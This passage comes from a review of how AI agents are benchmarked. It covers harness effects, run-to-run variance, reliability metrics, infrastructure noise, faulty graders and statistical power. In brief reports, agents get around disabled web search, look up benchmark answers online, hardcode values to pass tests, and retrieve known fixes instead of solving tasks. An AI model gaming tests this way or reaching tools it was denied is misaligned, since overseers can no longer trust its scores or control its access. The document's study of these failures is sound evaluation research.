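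Schema allows a cleaner comparison because it works with models from different companies. But it is harder to call Schema a memory, because much of its benefit comes from checking and planning procedures that its designers supplied. If those procedures count as part of the architecture, Fable 5 with Schema is a different architecture from Fable 5 in Claude Code.

### Do the gains carry over to other environments?

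The foundation objected to harnesses partly because it expected them to help only on ARC-AGI-3. Results from DiG-bench are some evidence that Schema helps elsewhere too. Zeng and colleagues tried it on the benchmark's 21 public games, in which the player discovers hidden rules by experimenting with short strings of text. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 games with the basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. DiG-bench came out in August, after Schema's first release, so the original design cannot have been fitted to it, although the team may have revised Schema since.

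Schema also matched the median of the top 50 human players on MazeBench. But all three benchmarks have exact rules that a short program can capture. It is an open question whether Schema would help with a messy software project or a conversation, where nobody can write a program that predicts the next observation.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested how well a harness change carries over to a more varied set of tasks. Rodionov ran one Codex-based agent, with the same code and tools throughout, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 text-based labyrinths called AGI Maze, and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent had two versions that differed in a single instruction. The baseline instruction is to keep working until the agent has finished. The Stop-and-report instruction is to stop and report any difficulty, after which a script reminds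 the agent of its goal and tells it to continue, without offering advice.

| Benchmark | Effect of Stop-and-report, in points |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | +1.4 to +7.3 |
| AGI Maze | −0.2 to +5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | −1.5 to +2.3 |

The ranges cover two models, each at two levels of effort, and the AGI Maze range also covers runs with and without practice mazes. Scores improved in seven of the eight maze comparisons. Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 without looking at AGI Maze results, so the benefit seems to have carried over to another kind of game. The changes on Terminal-Bench were small and went in both directions, so it is not clear that the benefit extends to practical work.

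Stop-and-report also used more computing power in every comparison on the two sets of games, by 2% to 52%. The agent may have done better because it reconsidered its approach or because it reasoned for longer, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

Rodionov then measured the advantage of a harness built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The harness organises the record by level and attempt, requires the agent to keep a written description of the game, and controls when to restart after a loss. It adds no information about any game's rules.

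| Model and effort | Stop-and-report | Specialised harness | Difference in points | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18.3 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 71.1% | 18.8 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 92.2% | 14.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 97.9% | 6.9 | 76% |

Whether stronger models need less help from the specialised harness depends on how the gain is measured, as with self-improving agents. The gain in points falls from about 18 to 7, which supports the idea that stronger models need less help because they can invent such procedures themselves. But the share of the distance to 100% that the harness closes rises from 28% to 76%, which suggests the opposite. Choosing between these measures is especially hard when scores are close to the maximum.

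Rodionov added only the automatic restarts to Stop-and-report, and this recovered between 34% and 60% of the advantage. The agent already had instructions for when to restart, and the script only made sure that the agent followed them.

The study did not test the specialised harness or the automatic restarts outside ARC-AGI-3, so it cannot show whether their larger gains would carry over. Extra experience can also hurt performance. With GPT-5.5, both versions of the agent did worse when they worked through seven practice mazes before the real one. With Sol, both did better at extra-high effort, but at maximum effort one improved and the other declined.

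Tools can also introduce contamination, because an agent may be able to look up a public game as it plays, whereas a model without tools can only draw on what it learned in training. Rodionov had disabled web search, but the agents found another way to reach it and tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. Rodionov excluded all five batches that contained such an attempt, whether or not the search had succeeded.

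## Running the same agent again: variation, disturbance and cost

A published benchmark score usually comes from a single run. When researchers run the same agent again on the same tasks, it tends to solve a slightly different set, and its score can change by several points. Anyone comparing two architectures needs to know how much scores vary between runs of the same architecture. A group at Princeton University has studied this more than most, first testing many language-model agents under the same conditions and then running them repeatedly.

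For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built software that can run almost any agent on nine benchmarks and record every call to the language model. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. They tested nine models in several harnesses, making 21,730 attempts at tasks at a cost of about $40,000.

Some of the models had adjustable reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher setting, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties, and most of the scores came from single runs. If extra reasoning made no difference, chance would produce 21 or more such results about one time in five, and more often if ties were common. The result is evidence against a large, consistent benefit from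 extra reasoning, but not good evidence of harm.

Harnesses designed for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose harness in 20 of 24 comparisons, although the general one was usually cheaper. Cost varied much more than accuracy. On a web-browsing benchmark, testing GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by only about two points.

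### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the agents' logs for particular kinds of behaviour. People checked samples of its flags and agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark.

Some agents succeeded without solving the task as intended. In eight cases, agents on AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark, found the benchmark's answers online, for example in a public copy of the dataset. Other agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests. Different kinds of failure could also get the same score. An agent that declined to answer would score zero, as would one that booked a flight with the wrong credit card.

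On AssistantBench, obstacles in the test environment, such as a crashed browser, appeared in the logs of 56% of failed attempts but only 2% of successful ones. Removing them would not have turned all those failures into successes, but the scores clearly depend on the browser software as well as the agents.

The researchers' most serious discovery was that an agent supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had tasks from the test itself among its built-in examples. They had already spent about $1,000 testing the agent, and they discarded all of its results.

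### Measuring consistency, robustness and predictability

The group behind Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has stopped adding new models while it concentrates on reliability, according to its website. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web searches and work with files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

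Their main measure of consistency depends on p, the share of those attempts that succeeded:

Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five attempts | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score. Scores are also slightly too high when there are few attempts. A task on which the agent has a 50% chance of success should score zero, but with five attempts it scores 0.2 on average. The full consistency score also reflects how much the agent's actions and its use of time and money vary between attempts.

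Robustness compares accuracy before and after a disturbance:

Robustness = accuracy with the disturbance / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

If a disturbance lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9. The researchers used three kinds of disturbance:

- They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
- They changed the format of dates, times and data, and renamed some of the fields that the agent's tools used.
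- They made tools fail at random, for example by timing out or returning a server error.

For predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0% to 100% after finishing a task:

Predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 80% confident scores 0.96 if it succeeded and 0.36 if it failed. The researchers also report two components of this ability. Calibration is whether tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination is whether the agent rates the tasks it solved higher than those it failed.

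Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers measure safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Most agents coped well with tool failures and format changes, while rewritten instructions affected some agents much more than others. The researchers find this surprising, but the tool failures may have been too mild to reveal much. The failure rate was set at 20% of calls, yet in the published pseudocode the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of calls.

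Rewriting the instructions also sometimes changed a task's difficulty. In one example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a rewritten version, the task is to find the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital.

### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores behind this conclusion, averaged over both benchmarks. These are the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability:

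| | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 57.9 points |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

The difference is smaller than it looks because reliability started much closer to its maximum. The better agent closed about 70% of the gap to perfect accuracy and 58% of the gap to perfect reliability.

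But most of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, which can rise even if an agent gets no better at judging whether it is right. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If it solved more tasks while still claiming 100% confidence, its reliability score would rise. Predictability therefore depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. Calibration and discrimination are more informative here. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

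Consistency also depends on accuracy. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than 10 of the other 14 agents, because it fails so many tasks every time. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has 50.3% accuracy. The researchers found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and frequent failure may be part of the reason.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. They were also slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

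While preparing this update, the researchers found and closed three ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers. The answers were in a file that agents could open, the benchmark's name appeared in file paths, and copies of the answers were available online. After readers pointed out a mistake, the researchers also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to every task without five identical outcomes.

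### Why the same agent behaves differently

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

The same agent often scores differently when it is run again on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 did not remove the variation, and it reduced the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview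 solved from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature 0 wherever a model allowed it, so some of their agents may have performed below their best.

Rounding explains much of the variation that remains. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, but to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing server load, and therefore batch size, as the main reason hosted models give different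 outputs for the same input.

One changed token can affect everything an agent does afterwards. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions. Longer tasks give attempts more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation in complex tasks involving several applications.

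An agent's total score can stay steady while the tasks it solves change from run to run. In six runs of the coding agent described in *SWE-agent* (2024), the score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues found similar instability in DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run with one of their harnesses. With five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

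The model itself may also change between runs. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name customers used to access it. Another service, OpenRouter, could send one request to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to an 8-bit copy. Researchers who have a model's weights can keep a fixed copy, but with a closed model they depend on the company that hosts it.

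### When a bigger machine raises the score

The computer an agent works on matters too. In 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource configurations. The strictest gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processing power, and shut down a task the moment it exceeded its allocation. The most generous had no limit.

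The model scored 6 points higher without a memory limit than with the strictest one. Tripling the strictest limit cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1% but did not significantly change the score, because most of the attempts that avoided these errors would have failed anyway. When the limit was relaxed further, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

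Both setups are reasonable tests, but they favor different agents. On one statistics task, some models start by installing standard data-science tools, which uses up the memory under a strict limit. Others write the code for the necessary mathematics themselves and can finish. The choice of limit could therefore reverse a ranking even if each agent behaved identically in both setups.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure this formally.

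### Faulty tasks and graders

Repeating a run does not correct errors in the grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding such errors. It covers whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to measure, and whether the grader accepts an outcome only when the agent has succeeded.

Their clearest example comes from the original airline tasks in τ-bench. In 38% of them, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks this by confirming that the booking database has not changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

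The do-nothing agent would also have perfect outcome consistency and robustness, since it ignores its instructions and never uses a tool. Rabanser and colleagues avoided many of the benchmark's known errors by using only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that had passed an independent check.

Graders can also be too strict. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. When researchers at Princeton University graded its work by hand, the score rose to 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved. The 17.7-point grading error was larger than many of the gaps researchers attribute to better design.

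OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on the same benchmark, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. After Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The two problems may be connected, because copying the original fix could let an agent pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions.

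Sometimes tasks are missing from a run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. On the full set, it could score from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose an agent solves 50 out of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the agent's success rate on the whole pool:

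Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

If a second agent has a similar score on a different 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors only about one time in 20, so the gap would need to be roughly 14 points to be convincing.

Many agent benchmarks have fewer tasks than this. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points with 50 tasks and about 10 points with 26. The reliability study used 26 airline tasks. On the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench, the best agent scored 72% and the next best 68%, a difference of two tasks.

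Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Here is an invented result for 100 shared tasks:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 40 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 40 |

Suppose agents A and B take the same 100 tasks, and A scores 55% and B scores 45%. The 80 tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to decide which agent is better. Of the other 20, A solved 15 and B solved 5. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The standard error of the 10-point difference is about 4.4 points, compared with about 7 if each agent had taken a different set of 100 tasks. This calculation requires both agents' results on each task, so publishing those results is more useful than publishing the totals alone.

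Repeating runs reduces the part of the error that comes from variation between runs. If every task were a coin toss for the agent, ten runs on 100 tasks would reduce the standard error from 5 points to 1.6. If the agent always solved the same half of the tasks and never solved the rest, all ten runs would give the same score, and the only uncertainty would come from the choice of tasks.

Real agents are somewhere in between. DeepSWE-preview's scores in the harness where it averaged 34.4% had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run on 500 tasks. Since variances add, about half of the variance comes from the run and half from the choice of tasks. This gives the following estimates:

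| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run | 2.1 points |
| 500 tasks, two runs | 1.8 points |
| 500 tasks, ten runs | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run | 1.5 points |

New tasks are therefore a better use of money than repeated runs for estimating one agent's general ability, if good ones are available. Repeated runs are much more valuable when comparing two agents on the same tasks. Suppose a second agent varies as much between runs as DeepSWE-preview and has the same advantage over it on every task. The standard error of the difference is 3.0 points if the agents take different sets of 500 tasks, 2.1 if they take the same set once, and 0.9 if they each take it five times, so a 3-point lead would be convincing only in the last case.

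An average score can depend heavily on one task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. If the group had five tasks, that one would account for the whole lead.

### Paying for repetition

Kapoor and colleagues knew that single runs were inadequate, but some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. They skipped one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

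GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost about $26,000, nearly two thirds of what the Princeton group spent on its 21,730 attempts. The error from run-to-run variation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four runs, or about $104,000. Comparing two equally expensive systems with five runs each would cost about $260,000. Few university groups could afford this, and the companies that can are often testing their own products.

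Some comparisons don't need repeated runs. Even if a system either completed or failed each of the 55 hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, the standard error of Astra's 62.7% score would be about 6.5 points. The 36-point gap between its two harnesses is far too large to blame on chance. The 3.4-point gap between its maximum and extra-high effort in the Standard harness could be due to chance, but a second run of each would cost more than $63,000.

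Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which calculates how many runs a test would need to detect a gap of a given size. A laboratory could first repeat a small sample of tasks to estimate how much its agent varies, then decide whether detecting the gap it hopes to find is worth the cost of the runs. The sample should include some of the longest tasks, even though they cost the most to repeat, because a sample of short ones would probably make the agent seem to vary less than it does.
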